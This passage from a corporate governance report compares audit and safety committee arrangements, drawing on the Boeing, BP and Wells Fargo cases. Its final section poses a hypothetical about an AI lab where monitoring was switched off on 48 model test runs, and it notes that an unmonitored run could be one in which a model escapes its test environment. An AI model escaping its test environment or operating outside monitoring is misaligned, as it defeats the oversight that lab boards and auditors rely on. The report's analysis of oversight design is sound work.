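Neither decision requires a company to have a safety committee. The lack of one was evidence that nobody on the board was monitoring the main risk. A full board or an audit committee that regularly examined safety could probably satisfy the duty too. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, who wrote the 2021 opinion, cites *Marchand* in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) for the point that directors have "great discretion" to design a system that suits their company. The duty doesn't require internal audit either, and it doesn't determine which committee should receive internal audit's findings.

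Zurn also distinguishes legal risk from business risk. Directors may not let the company knowingly break the law, but courts rarely second-guess how much business risk directors accept. This distinction could matter to OpenAI's company and Anthropic, which are both Delaware corporations. Skipping a safety test that a statute requires would create a legal risk. If a lab had only promised the test in a voluntary policy, a court might treat skipping it as a business risk, unless the promise had misled investors or created some other legal obligation.

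### What the Aerospace Safety Committee can do

In September 2019, Boeing announced a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee after an independent review of the company's safety practices (Boeing, 2019). The committee's first chair was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Boeing Names New Safety Panel* (2019). The board also made safety experience a factor in choosing new directors.

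The later settlement turned some of these changes into commitments to shareholders. Zurn explains that, under the settlement, Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety. Boeing also created a Product and Services Safety Organization, which reports to both the chief engineer and the safety committee.

Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) requires at least three independent directors, who should have relevant expertise "to the extent possible." Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2021) included the same caveat, but the board seems to have taken the expertise requirement seriously. According to Zurn, the committee's members between 2022 and 2024 all had extensive experience in engineering, manufacturing, aviation, aerospace or safety.

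The committee reviews Boeing's safety management and quality systems, its engineering organization, and its dealings with regulators. It makes recommendations to the board, but its charter gives it no express power to stop production or delay a delivery. It has some influence over executives' careers because it advises the compensation committee on the safety part of their performance reviews.

The committee can also consult any employee, hire outside experts at Boeing's expense, and hear in private from eight kinds of officer, including the chief engineer, the chief aerospace safety officer, the chief compliance officer, and vice presidents of quality and manufacturing. The head of internal audit is not one of the eight, and the charter doesn't mention internal audit. The committee could invite the head of internal audit as one of the "other individuals" it considers appropriate, but a director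 would have to think of it.

Internal audit stayed with the audit committee after Boeing created the safety committee. The audit committee's December 2023 charter still covers internal audit's performance, and its 2014 charter let the committee approve internal audit's own charter and advise on selecting and removing the head of internal audit. Boeing has therefore kept the usual functional reporting line and given the safety committee other sources of information.

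Most of those sources belong to management. For example, the committee oversees "Safety Assurance," which is part of the company's safety management system, run by the first and second lines. The ombudsperson comes closest to an independent source. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf, and the ombudsperson hears their concerns about interference. The safety committee advises on appointing and removing the ombudsperson, much as the audit committee does for the head of internal audit.

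### What directors knew before the door plug accident

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. The plane's body had arrived from the supplier Spirit AeroSystems with defective rivets. To repair them, Boeing workers removed the four bolts that held the plug in place, and nobody put them back. The workers did not record the removal, and nobody inspected the plug before Boeing delivered the plane.

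Shareholders sued again, but this time they couldn't argue that the directors had no safety reporting. According to Zurn, the board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and the safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Both committees received reports on some of the weaknesses that the accident exposed.

| Subject | What reached the safety committee | What reached the audit committee |
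|---|---|---|
| False or mistaken sign-offs on production steps | Allegations and management's plans to correct the problem | Yearly reports that rated it a high priority; in 2023, no meaningful improvement |
| Control of tools | Two 2023 reports of possible loose parts after someone used the wrong tool | Plans to track tools and improve the process for reporting lost ones |
| Spirit's defects | Figures on defects from suppliers and plans to reduce them | The need to repair Spirit's parts and the cost of doing so |
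| Pressure on staff who do certification work for the FAA | A 2022 survey of those staff | Management's work on preventing interference and retaliation |
| Records of removed parts | Nothing specific that the shareholders identified | A general mention of FAA investigations and notices |

The last row is closest to the accident. The FAA had taken numerous formal or informal actions since 2019 over Boeing's policy on removals, according to a plea agreement that the shareholders quoted. The yearly compliance reports mentioned FAA letters and notices, but the shareholders didn't show that directors knew what the letters and notices were about. An internal auditor who sorted the notices by subject could have told both committees that the same problem kept recurring.

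To find missing records, the auditors would also have had to start with a list of repairs that required opening a door plug and check that each had a removal record and an inspection. A sample of existing removal records would show only whether workers had filled them in properly. Directors with manufacturing experience would be more likely to ask auditors to start with the repairs.

At least one internal audit finding, about weak controls over the tool inventory, did reach the directors, though Zurn doesn't specify which committee received it. So audit results about production could reach the board without a formal line to the safety committee. But nobody alleged that tool control contributed to the accident. Auditors can report only on what they have examined, so the choice of audits mattered at least as much here as who received the results.

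Management acknowledged to the audit committee that the number of false or mistaken sign-offs had stayed steady from 2021 through 2023 despite new training and simpler instructions. It attributed much of the problem to employees' confusion. An independent audit could have tested that explanation. If workers understood the rules but broke them to keep up with the production schedule, more training wouldn't have helped. There is no public evidence that workers did this, but the directors seem to have had mainly management's explanation to rely on.

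Managers also assessed the risks of a production schedule they were responsible for meeting. In April 2023, they told the board that supplier disruptions and delivery performance were risks, but concluded that the planned rate was "proceeding with manageable risk." Deloitte, the external auditor, warned the audit committee about workforce productivity, but it was assessing management's financial estimates, not the safety of the planes.

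The safety committee met within a day of the accident and twice more in the following week. Some of its members were due to join an inspection of the factory on January 18. This was a large improvement on the optional call 25 days after the 2018 crash. An audit committee tied to the quarterly accounts might have struggled to do the same. But this response doesn't show that the safety committee was better at finding problems before an accident.

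Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026. She concluded that the reports described general risks that management was working on, and that these were "yellow flags" that did not oblige the board to act. The ruling means only that the shareholders failed to allege bad faith in enough detail. It does not show that the committee did its job well. It also suggests that directors can satisfy the *Caremark* duty with regular reports that come mostly from management, so a board that wants independent findings will have to demand them even if the law does not require them.

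### What outside investigators found

The FAA began a special audit after the accident. By March 4, 2024, it had identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance, including some in which Boeing and Spirit failed to follow quality control requirements. Zurn does not say how many of these Boeing's internal auditors already knew about, so the total can't be used to judge the auditors' work. It does show how much an independent team could find in two months by comparing the work with the rules.

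A separate panel of experts had been studying Boeing's safety culture since 2023. Congress had ordered the review after the 737 MAX crashes, and the FAA published the panel's report on February 26, 2024. The experts reviewed seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and conducted over 250 interviews. They found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. They also found that reorganizing Boeing's certification staff had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

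The safety committee already knew something about this subject from the 2022 staff survey and its regular updates on Speak Up, Boeing's system for reporting safety concerns. The panel added interviews by people who didn't work for Boeing's management. Employees who feared for their pay had more reason to be frank with these interviewers than with someone who reported to their executives.

The panel's findings weaken the assumption that expert directors with frequent briefings will learn how a safety system works on the factory floor. Boeing's safety committee already had the authority to interview employees and hire outsiders, but part-time directors can't do hundreds of interviews themselves. Internal auditors could do much of that work every year if the committee had enough say over the audit plan to schedule it. The panel wasn't investigating the door plug accident or comparing board committees,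 however, so its findings can't show that having internal audit report to the safety committee would have prevented the accident.

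## BP's safety and audit committees after Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

Boeing had no board committee for safety before the 737 MAX crashes, but the oil company BP had one before two major disasters. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, sinking the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killing 11 people. BP had both a safety committee and an audit committee on both dates, so its history helps show whether having two committees is enough. The safety committee was originally called the Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee, and by 2010 it had become the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee.

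The most detailed evidence on BP's audits comes from the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), often called the Baker Panel after its chair, former US Secretary of State James Baker. BP formed and funded it after an urgent recommendation from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents. The panel studied BP's five US refineries in 2006 and, with its staff, interviewed more than 700 people. It judged BP against best practice, not legal compliance. It didn't investigate what caused the explosion, so its findings can't prove that better audits would have prevented it.

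The panel focused on process safety, which means preventing accidents such as leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls, which usually hurt one worker. BP had greatly reduced personal injuries, and its managers mistook this for evidence that the refineries were also controlling process hazards.

### What the refinery audits checked

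The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, requires refineries to audit their process safety at least every three years. BP's refining business used specialist teams for this, separate from the company's internal audit department. Almost all the auditors were BP employees from other sites. BP required them to have ten years of experience, though not in auditing, and gave them no formal audit training. A visit usually lasted one working week, which the Baker Panel considered very little time for a thorough review of a refinery.

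The teams spent most of that week checking compliance in the field, but mainly to find out whether the refinery had the management systems that the law required. BP doesn't appear to have used the audits to check whether those systems were making the refinery safer. BP's own investigators were harsher about Texas City. They concluded that auditors there had concentrated on documented systems instead of practice, such as whether staff followed operating procedures, and had appeared to ignore the site's history of incidents and near misses.

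The panel's technical consultants believed that several of the weaknesses they found at two refineries had existed during earlier audits, and that BP's audit teams had missed them. The problem was the scope of the audits and the skill of the auditors, so sending the reports to a different committee would not have revealed these weaknesses, although directors who read the reports closely might have demanded longer visits or better-trained auditors.

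### How far the results went

After each audit, the report went to the refinery's manager, its safety staff and its process safety committee. BP gave them little guidance on what to do next. According to the Baker Panel, little if any of the information reached top executives. John Manzoni, who ran BP's refining and marketing business, would hear either that a site complied or that certain things needed attention. He sometimes received a summary of findings or discussed audits with the internal auditors. The vice-president for safety and technology in his business did not receive the process safety audit reports.

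Refinery managers also set the deadlines for fixing findings and decided when the work was complete. Nobody from outside the refinery checked until the next audit, about three years later. At Cherry Point in Washington State, staff had closed a 2002 finding about untested fire-water systems because they intended to do the tests. The 2005 auditors found that staff still hadn't done them.

The same kinds of problem appeared in consecutive audits at all five refineries.

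| Refinery | Earlier audit | Later audit |
|---|---|---|
| Texas City | 2001: many inspections of valves, vessels, tanks and piping not done on schedule | 2004: valves, vessels, tanks and piping overdue again, along with many safety recommendations |
| Carson | 2002: 650 pressure relief valves and 62 pressure vessels overdue for inspection | 2005: 134 relief valves and 166 vessels overdue |
| Toledo | 2001: 44 pressure safety valves overdue for testing | 2004: 54 overdue |
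| Whiting | 2001: more than 10% of relief valves overdue | 2003: 100 relief valves and 534 critical alarm components overdue |
| Cherry Point | 2002: actions from hazard reviews, investigations and audits past their deadlines | 2005: three high-priority recommendations from 2002 still open |

The later Texas City audit took place in May 2004, ten months before the explosion. BP's chief executive, John Browne, acknowledged afterwards that some audits had repeatedly found the same issues.

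Most of this happened because managers failed to act. Refinery staff knew about the overdue inspections, and managers above them knew that BP was bad at completing its corrective actions. But reporting failed too, because BP didn't review the refineries' past audits for shared problems until 2006. A committee that received all five refineries' reports could have noticed the pattern years earlier, even without engineering expertise.

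### What the internal auditors found and what directors saw

Each year, BP's internal auditors reviewed the findings of the company's broader health, safety and environmental audits. In March 2004 they reported that BP's processes for completing corrective actions were weak and that leaders were not paying enough attention to the problem. Another internal audit that year reached a similar conclusion about the refining and marketing business. The Baker Panel lists only managers, including Manzoni, as recipients of that second report.

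The managers accepted the finding and promised to clear the "significant backlog of overdue action items" by April 1, 2005. The Texas City refinery exploded nine days before the deadline. The panel did not link the backlog to the explosion, but the episode shows that work can remain undone even after a senior executive receives a correct internal audit finding and agrees with it. In August 2005 the internal auditors wrote that the safety audits were losing credibility because "no one is apparently concerned as to whether subsequent actions are completed."

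Information passed through more steps before it reached the directors. Each refinery manager wrote a yearly report, and managers combined these reports first for all refining, then for refining and marketing, and finally for the whole company. The safety committee received the company-wide report, which no longer showed results for individual refineries, so a director could not have seen that one site had hundreds of overdue inspections.

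The committee did receive general warnings. The report for 2001 described a failure of equipment or operations as a "high risk issue" and mentioned a major outage at Texas City. The next year, managers told the committee that no part of the business had completed all the corrective actions from its own incident investigations. They also promised to monitor overdue inspections and leaks of hazardous material. None of the later reports gave the results, though a director who remembered the promise could have asked for them.

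The report for 2004 included a summary of audit findings, among them "widespread tolerance of non-compliance with basic HSE rules" (health, safety and environment). Directors might not have received this serious warning before the explosion. The report for 2003 mentioned events from early 2004, so managers evidently finished these reports some time after the year ended.

Other parts of the reports were reassuring. Managers regularly presented falling injury rates as evidence of good safety performance. For 2003, they reported that major incidents involving failures of equipment or operations had fallen from 63 to 37. The panel objected that serious process accidents are too rare for a year-to-year change to show whether a company is getting safer.

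The panel found a "substantial gulf" between BP's actual process safety performance and the company's perception of it, and concluded that the board could and should do more. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said that executives and the board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" safety audits and risk information (quoted in Claims Journal, 2007).

The safety committee's problem seems to have been partly missing information and partly weak follow-up. The directors did not get the detailed audit results, and a functional reporting line from internal audit could have fixed that. They did get several general warnings but, as far as the panel's account shows, did not make managers prove that the repairs had happened. The reporting line would have made that easier by giving them names, numbers and missed deadlines, but they would still have had to pursue the managers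 responsible.

### A specialist audit team beside internal audit

After the Texas City explosion, BP moved refinery safety audits from the refining business to a new group-wide Safety and Operations function. The new system was still taking shape, so the Baker Panel could describe only what BP told it about the plans. All the specialist auditors would receive outside training, and BP would hire about half of them from other organizations. Each audit would take about 60 days, including ten at the site. The auditors would choose sites partly by risk, test whether people followed procedures, and verify that managers had completed corrective actions.

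BP's internal auditors would then review the specialists' work once a year, including how rigorous it was and which sites they had chosen. This is sensible because the specialists know how refineries work, and the auditors don't need the same technical knowledge to notice that the specialists have skipped a dangerous site or accepted a promise as proof of a repair.

But the specialists were still part of management, which puts them in the second line of the IIA's model. If a refinery missed a deadline, they would tell senior refining managers, the head of refining and marketing, and the group chief executive. In the plan the panel describes, overdue findings don't go to either board committee. If the chief executive accepted the delay, the directors would depend on the internal auditors to tell them about it.

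The panel thought the new system would greatly improve BP's audits if the company implemented it properly and kept it going. It also recommended that the board hire an independent monitor to report to it annually for at least five years. BP retained a panel member, the retired refining executive Duane Wilson, as an outside expert to advise the board on process safety for five years.

OSHA inspected the Texas City refinery again in 2009 and cited BP for 439 alleged "willful" violations, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). In August 2010 BP agreed to pay a $50.6 million penalty for failing to fix problems that OSHA had already identified. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that little had changed in BP's management of the refinery, even though BP had a safety committee, a specialist audit team and an internal audit department.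 The report doesn't establish whether the new specialist auditors had missed the problems or managers had ignored them.

### What the Deepwater Horizon investigators found

By 2010, BP's safety committee had a broader role than before Texas City. It received quarterly safety data in a document called the Orange Book and had access to the board's outside expert. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that none of BP's independent directors had a background in refinery operations and process safety. The agency had recommended in 2007 that BP appoint someone with that background to the committee. None of the committee's independent members had professional experience in offshore drilling either.

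The Orange Book had limited measures of process safety, and the investigators thought that directors without relevant experience may have relied entirely on BP's employees to point out what was missing. An internal auditor could have helped by checking the data and explaining its gaps. The investigators suggested that an expert director might have improved the board's oversight, but they didn't claim this would have prevented the blowout.

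BP developed a stronger risk management system after Texas City, and chief executive Tony Hayward told shareholders that 47 of its 54 exploration and production sites had adopted it by the end of 2009. But the investigation also found that BP had not effectively applied the related safety practices at Macondo, or carried out the system's requirements for rigs it hired from contractors.

An auditor could have looked for this gap by choosing several hired rigs and checking whether BP had done the required risk assessments for their wells. An audit that covered only the sites where BP had already introduced the system could have missed it, so the scope of the audit plan mattered whichever committee approved it.

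Transocean, the contractor that owned the rig, also had an audit committee and a safety committee. In 2010, the year of the disaster, its audit committee met 17 times and its safety committee met once. The company still awarded bonuses for its best year in safety, which it measured mainly by injuries and near-injuries to individual workers. The Chemical Safety Board also cites the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, which exploded the same year. The mine's board had a safety committee that was supposed to meet at least every six months but had not met for 13 months. Internal auditors who report only to a committee that rarely meets could wait a long time to present an urgent finding.

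The official investigations provide limited evidence on reporting lines. The Chemical Safety Board's discussion of governance focuses on directors' expertise and what companies told their shareholders. The agency's investigation summary attributes the Deepwater Horizon blowout to weak safeguards, poor management systems, human and organizational factors, a culture focused on personal safety, and inadequate regulation. Better reporting to directors could have affected only some of these. A presidential commission also investigated the disaster, but the Belfer Center's *How BP Commission Dropped Ball* argues that it should have examined BP's governance more closely, including how the board and senior managers had responded to the Texas City inquiries.

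### How BP divides the work today

BP still keeps the two committees separate. BP says its audit committee reviews the integrity of internal and external audit and the effectiveness of internal control. The safety and sustainability committee oversees how the company manages significant non-financial risks, including safety, according to BP's *Our approach to sustainability*. BP's descriptions are better evidence of the committees' formal duties than of how directors handle a difficult finding.

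Under this division, the audit committee may not see why an overdue relief valve inspection is urgent, while the safety committee has no say over the audit plan. Joint meetings are an obvious remedy, and BP's experience before 2005 suggests an agenda for them. The head of internal audit could show both committees the same list of overdue findings, with the site, responsible manager and original deadline for each. The committees could then agree on which repairs the auditors should verify in person. In 2004, such a list would have given BP's directors details that the yearly summaries left out, including which refineries kept missing their inspections.

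## Wells Fargo's sales scandal and its separate risk and audit committees

Large US banks must separate their risk and audit committees, whereas BP chose to separate safety and audit. A bank's parent company needs a risk committee once its assets reach $50 billion (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). From $100 billion, the Federal Reserve applies *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023), which requires overseeing risk management to be the committee's "sole and exclusive function," so the audit committee can't also serve as the risk committee.

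The Federal Reserve also gives the risk committee its own source of information by requiring the chief risk officer to report directly to both the committee and the chief executive. The officer must tell the committee about weaknesses in risk management and new risks. At least one committee member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

These requirements don't mention internal audit, which usually still reports to the audit committee. A bank's risk committee therefore hears mainly from the second line, and its audit committee from the third. This is the closest established model for a lab that keeps internal audit under its audit committee and gives safety oversight to another committee.

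Wells Fargo had separate risk and audit committees during its sales scandal. It created the Risk Committee in 2011 and filled it with the chairs of the board's other standing committees, so the chair of the audit committee, called the Audit and Examination Committee, sat on both. The chief auditor, David Julian, reported to that chair.

### What the internal auditors tested

Wells Fargo's retail arm, the Community Bank, set sales goals so high that its leaders often expected only half the regions to meet them. Under this pressure, thousands of employees broke the rules, for example by opening accounts without customers' consent. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) is the independent directors' account of what went wrong. Their lawyers held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, but Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, declined to be interviewed.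 The directors were also partly investigating themselves, so their chronology is more reliable than their judgment of the board.

The bank's investigators had identified the cause by August 2004, when they reported that employees felt they couldn't meet the sales goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs. They recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals. The chief auditor at the time received the report, but the directors found no evidence that anyone passed its recommendations to more senior people.

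In 2011 and 2013, the internal auditors examined the teams meant to catch improper sales, and both times rated their processes "Effective." In 2013 they were satisfied because the bank detected violations and fired the employees responsible. They did not ask why so many employees were cheating. In 2012 they reviewed incentive pay in the branches and concluded that it balanced sales against service and quality. They relied mainly on the written pay plans and did not interview bankers about how the plans worked in practice.

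The auditors also didn't follow up on a direct warning. In July 2012, the head of internal investigations emailed senior auditors about "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters." One recipient said he had assumed that the investigator was dealing with it.

The most serious gap came later, when no audit from 2014 to 2016 properly tested how branches opened accounts, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) found that the 2014 audits Julian cited as covering sales risks were of telephone and online sales. The auditors planned to cover branch sales practices in a 2015 audit of account opening, but dropped them that October. Julian told the audit committee in November and again in February 2016 that the audit would include them. He testified that he didn't learn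 of the change until March.

### Which directors heard what

The directors' report makes it possible to follow the problem from one committee to another.

| Date | Who heard | What they heard |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2013 | Audit committee | Sales misconduct cases, listed in most quarters among other kinds of employee wrongdoing |
| February 2014 | Risk committee and full board | Sales practices were a significant risk |
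| February 2015 | Audit committee | Internal audits of sales practices in 2014 had found nothing to report |
| February 2015 | Risk committee | The risk had fallen from high to medium |
| May 2015 | Risk committee | The bank had dismissed 230 employees after an investigation that began in Southern California |
| October 2015 | Full board | A consultant's review, and a presentation by Tolstedt that many directors thought understated the problem |
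| November 2015 | Audit committee | Sales cases made up about a quarter of internal investigations |
| May 2016 | Audit committee | 1,327 employees had left over sales violations in 2014 and 960 in 2015 |
| September 2016 | Full board | The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees since the start of 2011 |

The audit committee saw the misconduct first but had little reason to single it out. The internal auditors' quarterly reports were 50 to 150 pages long and listed sales cases alongside embezzlement and expense fraud. The directors said the cases lacked emphasis partly because they had no material effect on the financial statements. This is good evidence that an audit committee may overlook a serious problem because it costs the company little money at first. A skipped capability test at an AI lab might not affect the accounts at all.

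Fortune (2017) judged the board more harshly, arguing that it had received fair warning years earlier. The audit committee did receive warnings, but nobody had analyzed them for the committee or explained that the cases might have a common cause.

After newspaper articles exposed the misconduct in late 2013, the risk committee took over much of the oversight and asked better questions. Before its May 2015 meeting, it requested the total number of dismissals, but the answer it received was misleading. A draft presentation showed that about 1% of the regional bank's employees had lost their jobs over sales violations in 2013 and 2014, but managers and lawyers deleted the figure during a telephone call. The directors think they did so most likely because Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's risk officer, called the figure unreliable and Tolstedt supported her.

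The head of internal investigations had defended the data, which showed 2,522 dismissals and resignations over the two years. The committee heard about only the 230 dismissals from one investigation. When another committee set executives' pay in February 2016, directors still believed the problem was mostly confined to Southern California.

A direct reporting line from internal audit to the risk committee would not necessarily have corrected this. Julian spoke to the committee at the same May 2015 meeting and, according to the OCC, said that the auditors had done several relevant audits and found nothing systemic, which gave the committee more false reassurance.

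### The case against the chief auditor

In January 2020, the OCC brought charges against Julian and Paul McLinko, who oversaw audits of the Community Bank. After a 38-day hearing and a recommendation from an administrative law judge, Acting Comptroller Michael Hsu ruled against both men in January 2025. He found that Julian had recklessly failed to plan adequate audits, alert the board to the misconduct, and consider three risk events in recommendations on incentive pay.

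On the second charge, Hsu found that Julian had repeatedly told the audit committee that controls were generally effective without explaining that nobody was testing for the misconduct. In April 2014, months after reading newspaper reports about the misconduct, Julian presented an assessment that rated the Community Bank's risk management satisfactory. In October 2015, the auditors concluded that the bank's management of sales risks needed improvement, but an OCC examiner testified that they never shared this opinion outside the audit department. They did not tell the board about the weakness until May 2017, after the bank had abolished the sales goals.

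Julian replied that he had reported the problem and had no duty to repeat information that directors already had or were receiving from others. He argued that too much repetition would make the important warnings easy to miss. Hsu answered that the misconduct had continued for nearly four years, so the board clearly needed to hear about it again. He also thought the duty to report would be unenforceable if an auditor could avoid it by pointing to someone else who knew. This matters for a company with two committees, because an auditor could easily assume that the other committee is already dealing with a problem.

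Julian and McLinko also argued that the OCC should judge them only by the IIA's standards. Hsu called those standards a baseline and applied the OCC's stricter rules for banks. He rejected Julian's further argument that monitoring the business was enough while its controls were changing. Monitoring could show how risky the business was, but not whether the controls worked.

Hsu imposed a $7 million penalty on Julian and a $1.5 million penalty on McLinko, and both appealed to a federal court. In April 2025, under new leadership, the OCC settled with Julian for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000. Both men also accepted personal cease-and-desist orders, according to the OCC (2025). Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025) reports that they didn't admit wrongdoing. The settlements ended the appeal, so no federal court ruled on the findings. The agency later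 settled its last Wells Fargo case, against Russ Anderson, for no money, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

Julian considers his settlement close to a vindication. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, he accuses the OCC of blaming him to hide its own poor supervision. He also cites a May 2015 email in which an OCC examiner wrote that "management is the issue" and that focusing on audit gave managers a "free ride." The email supports his claim that managers deserved more of the blame, but it doesn't establish that the audits were adequate. An email Julian wrote in September 2016 is stronger evidence about the audits than the original penalty or the small settlement. In it, he told a colleague that he didn't think his department had tested for this kind of activity in the Community Bank.

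Julian's account of his departure also suggests that a formal reporting line to directors doesn't always keep an executive from deciding when the chief auditor leaves. He told American Banker that after he had spent about a year on paid leave, the new chief executive, Charlie Scharf, decided he should retire. The audit committee may have authorized the decision, which the IIA's Standards now require boards to do.

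### Which failures came from having two committees

The division between committees did contribute. Before 2014, the audit committee received reports of cheating, while the Human Resources committee oversaw the risks of incentive pay. The Human Resources committee's materials didn't raise concerns about cheating, so neither committee had all the information needed to connect the sales pressure to the misconduct. In 2016, the audit committee received accurate yearly figures four months before the full board learned the overall total. The directors' report doesn't explain the delay. The audit and risk committees held only three joint meetings between January 2009 and September 2016, although they had members in common who could also share information between them.

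The gaps in the audits had a different cause. The audits did not test what happened when a customer opened an account in a branch, so sending the same reports to the risk committee would not have revealed it. A risk committee with power over the audit plan might have insisted on that test, but the audit committee could have done so too. The OCC cites evidence that by May 2015 the audit committee was pressing Julian to cover sales practices. The committee needed to check the audits' final scope as well as approve their subject.

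Wells Fargo also weakened the risk committee's main source of information by how it divided its control functions. Risk managers in each business answered mainly to the head of that business. The chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, relied on Russ Anderson for much of what he knew about the Community Bank and had little power to make Tolstedt change anything. The Federal Reserve requires the chief risk officer to report to the risk committee, but this can't work well if the officer has poor information. A lab's safety committee would have the same problem if the lab's head of safety relied on product managers to report their own teams' failures.

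Management's misleading reports probably did the most damage in 2015, because by then the risk committee was investigating. Its chair, Enrique Hernandez, challenged Tolstedt's presentation and concluded that she was minimizing the problem, but he still didn't have the correct figures. An internal auditor could have checked the figure of 230 dismissals against personnel records, which would have required no special knowledge of banking.

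The directors concluded that they should have centralized risk management sooner, demanded more detailed plans from managers, and pushed harder for Tolstedt's removal. They did not list the division between committees as a mistake, though several of their reforms suggest that responsibility for employees' conduct had been unclear.

### How the bank changed its committees

Wells Fargo kept separate committees and gave four of them broader duties. In early 2017, it combined its ethics office, internal investigations, and oversight of sales practices and complaints into one office under the risk committee. The audit committee took on the company's compliance culture, and the Human Resources Committee got a larger role in overseeing incentive pay, dismissals and the ethics hotline. The Corporate Responsibility Committee was to receive better information on customer complaints.

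The changes still leave related evidence with different committees. If sales pressure returned, one committee might see rising complaints while another saw employees leaving. To address this, the Wells Fargo board required the new ethics office to report to all the directors at least twice a year. The board did not announce any move of internal audit away from the audit committee. A lab that copied this arrangement could ask internal audit to check that the ethics office's reports included the most serious cases from every committee.

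The Federal Reserve (2018) was not satisfied with these changes and, in a letter to the board, demanded better reporting from senior management and a risk management structure independent of the business lines. It also capped the bank's assets until the bank improved. The cap ended in 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2026) lifted the rest of its order in March 2026, after two outside reviews. The bank had to show that its improved governance and risk management worked in practice, which took far longer than rewriting the committees' charters.

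## Comparing the reporting arrangements on one safety finding

Boeing, BP and Wells Fargo all leave internal audit with the audit committee. The board of an AI lab could do the same, but it has four other main options:

- Audit committee only: internal audit reports to the audit committee on everything, including safety.
- Safety committee only: internal audit reports to the safety committee on everything, including financial controls. The NYSE's rules prevent this, but Nasdaq's don't.
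- Split reporting: one audit team reports to the safety committee on safety and to the audit committee on everything else.
- Separate safety audit team: a second team, with its own head, audits safety for the safety committee. The existing team stays under the audit committee.
- Full board: internal audit reports to all the directors together.

The table shows who would hold the functional powers over safety audits under each option.

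| Arrangement | Charter | Audit plan | Budget | Safety findings | Appointment, appraisal and removal of the lead auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit committee only | Audit committee | Audit committee | Audit committee | Audit committee | Audit committee |
| Safety committee only | Safety committee | Safety committee | Safety committee | Safety committee | Safety committee |
| Split reporting | Full board | Each committee approves its own part | Audit committee | Safety committee | Audit committee, after consulting the safety committee |
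| Separate safety audit team | Safety committee | Safety committee | Safety committee | Safety committee | Safety committee |
| Full board | Full board | Full board | Full board | Full board | Full board |

Boards could set up split reporting in other ways. This version gives the audit committee the powers that can't be divided, because a listed company can't put executives on that committee.

### Forty-eight unmonitored test runs

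Suppose a lab's safety framework promises automated monitoring of every internal test run in which a model can use tools such as a web browser. Internal auditors check the 400 such runs from one quarter against the monitoring records and find no records for 48 of them, or 12%. An engineering team had switched the monitors off because they slowed the tests. The head of research, who is responsible for fixing the problem, says the runs were low risk, wants the auditors to rate the finding as minor, and offers to fix the problem within six months.

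Some of the 48 runs had also produced results that the safety committee relied on when it approved a model's release a month earlier. At this lab, the safety committee can delay releases and stop tests, while the audit committee can only ask the board to do so.

If internal audit reports only to the audit committee, the finding probably waits for the next quarterly meeting. The directors will know to ask who approved the exception and why nobody noticed it. But they may underestimate the finding, because in accounting the size of a gap is often a fair guide to its importance. A company that fails to check 12% of its small payments can lose only a limited amount of money, whereas a single unmonitored run could be the one in which a model escaped its test environment. Directors who think 88% coverage is nearly good enough might accept the six-month deadline. If they are worried and want the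 tests stopped, they have to persuade other directors. The audit committee's advantage is in follow-up, since it is used to keeping a finding open until the auditors have retested the control. The head of research also couldn't get the chief audit executive dismissed without convincing directors who don't work for the company.

A safety committee would be more likely to ask first what the models could reach during the 48 runs, and it could stop similar tests the same day. It would then have to decide whether to reopen its own release decision, and directors outside the committee might not know the question had come up. Its members would determine how well it protected the auditors, because no listing rule keeps executives off a safety committee. If the chief executive were a member, the auditors would be asking the head of research's boss to protect them.

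Under split reporting, this finding goes to the safety committee if everyone agrees it is about safety. But the head of research could call it a problem with engineering procedures, which would send it to the audit committee. Split reporting also protects the auditors less than it appears to. If the head of research later complains that the chief audit executive is careless and hard to work with, the audit committee has to judge the complaint, and it may not have heard the finding that provoked it.

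With a separate safety audit team, the lab could hire people who understand test environments, and they might have found the gap earlier. For emerging risks, Steve Weber, a consultant quoted in Tapestry Networks' *Artificial intelligence and the board* (2025), similarly suggests giving one person an office separate from the chief risk officer's, with its own budget and the freedom to experiment. But a small team that depends on one committee for its plan, money and jobs has no one else to turn to if that committee sides with management. The two audit teams might also fail to notice that the same manager was responsible for problems found in both areas.

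The full board can do everything the two committees can, and nobody has to decide which committee a finding belongs to. However, the chief executive is usually a director, so the auditors would present the finding in front of the head of research's boss unless the other directors met them without the chief executive. Following up is also harder, because no particular director has to remember the deadline. Boards also differ in how often they discuss such subjects. The consulting firm Protiviti surveyed 772 directors and executives in late 2025 and found that 26% of boards discussed AI at every meeting (*Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*, 2026). An AI lab's board surely discusses AI more often than most, but much of the discussion could be about products and computing power.

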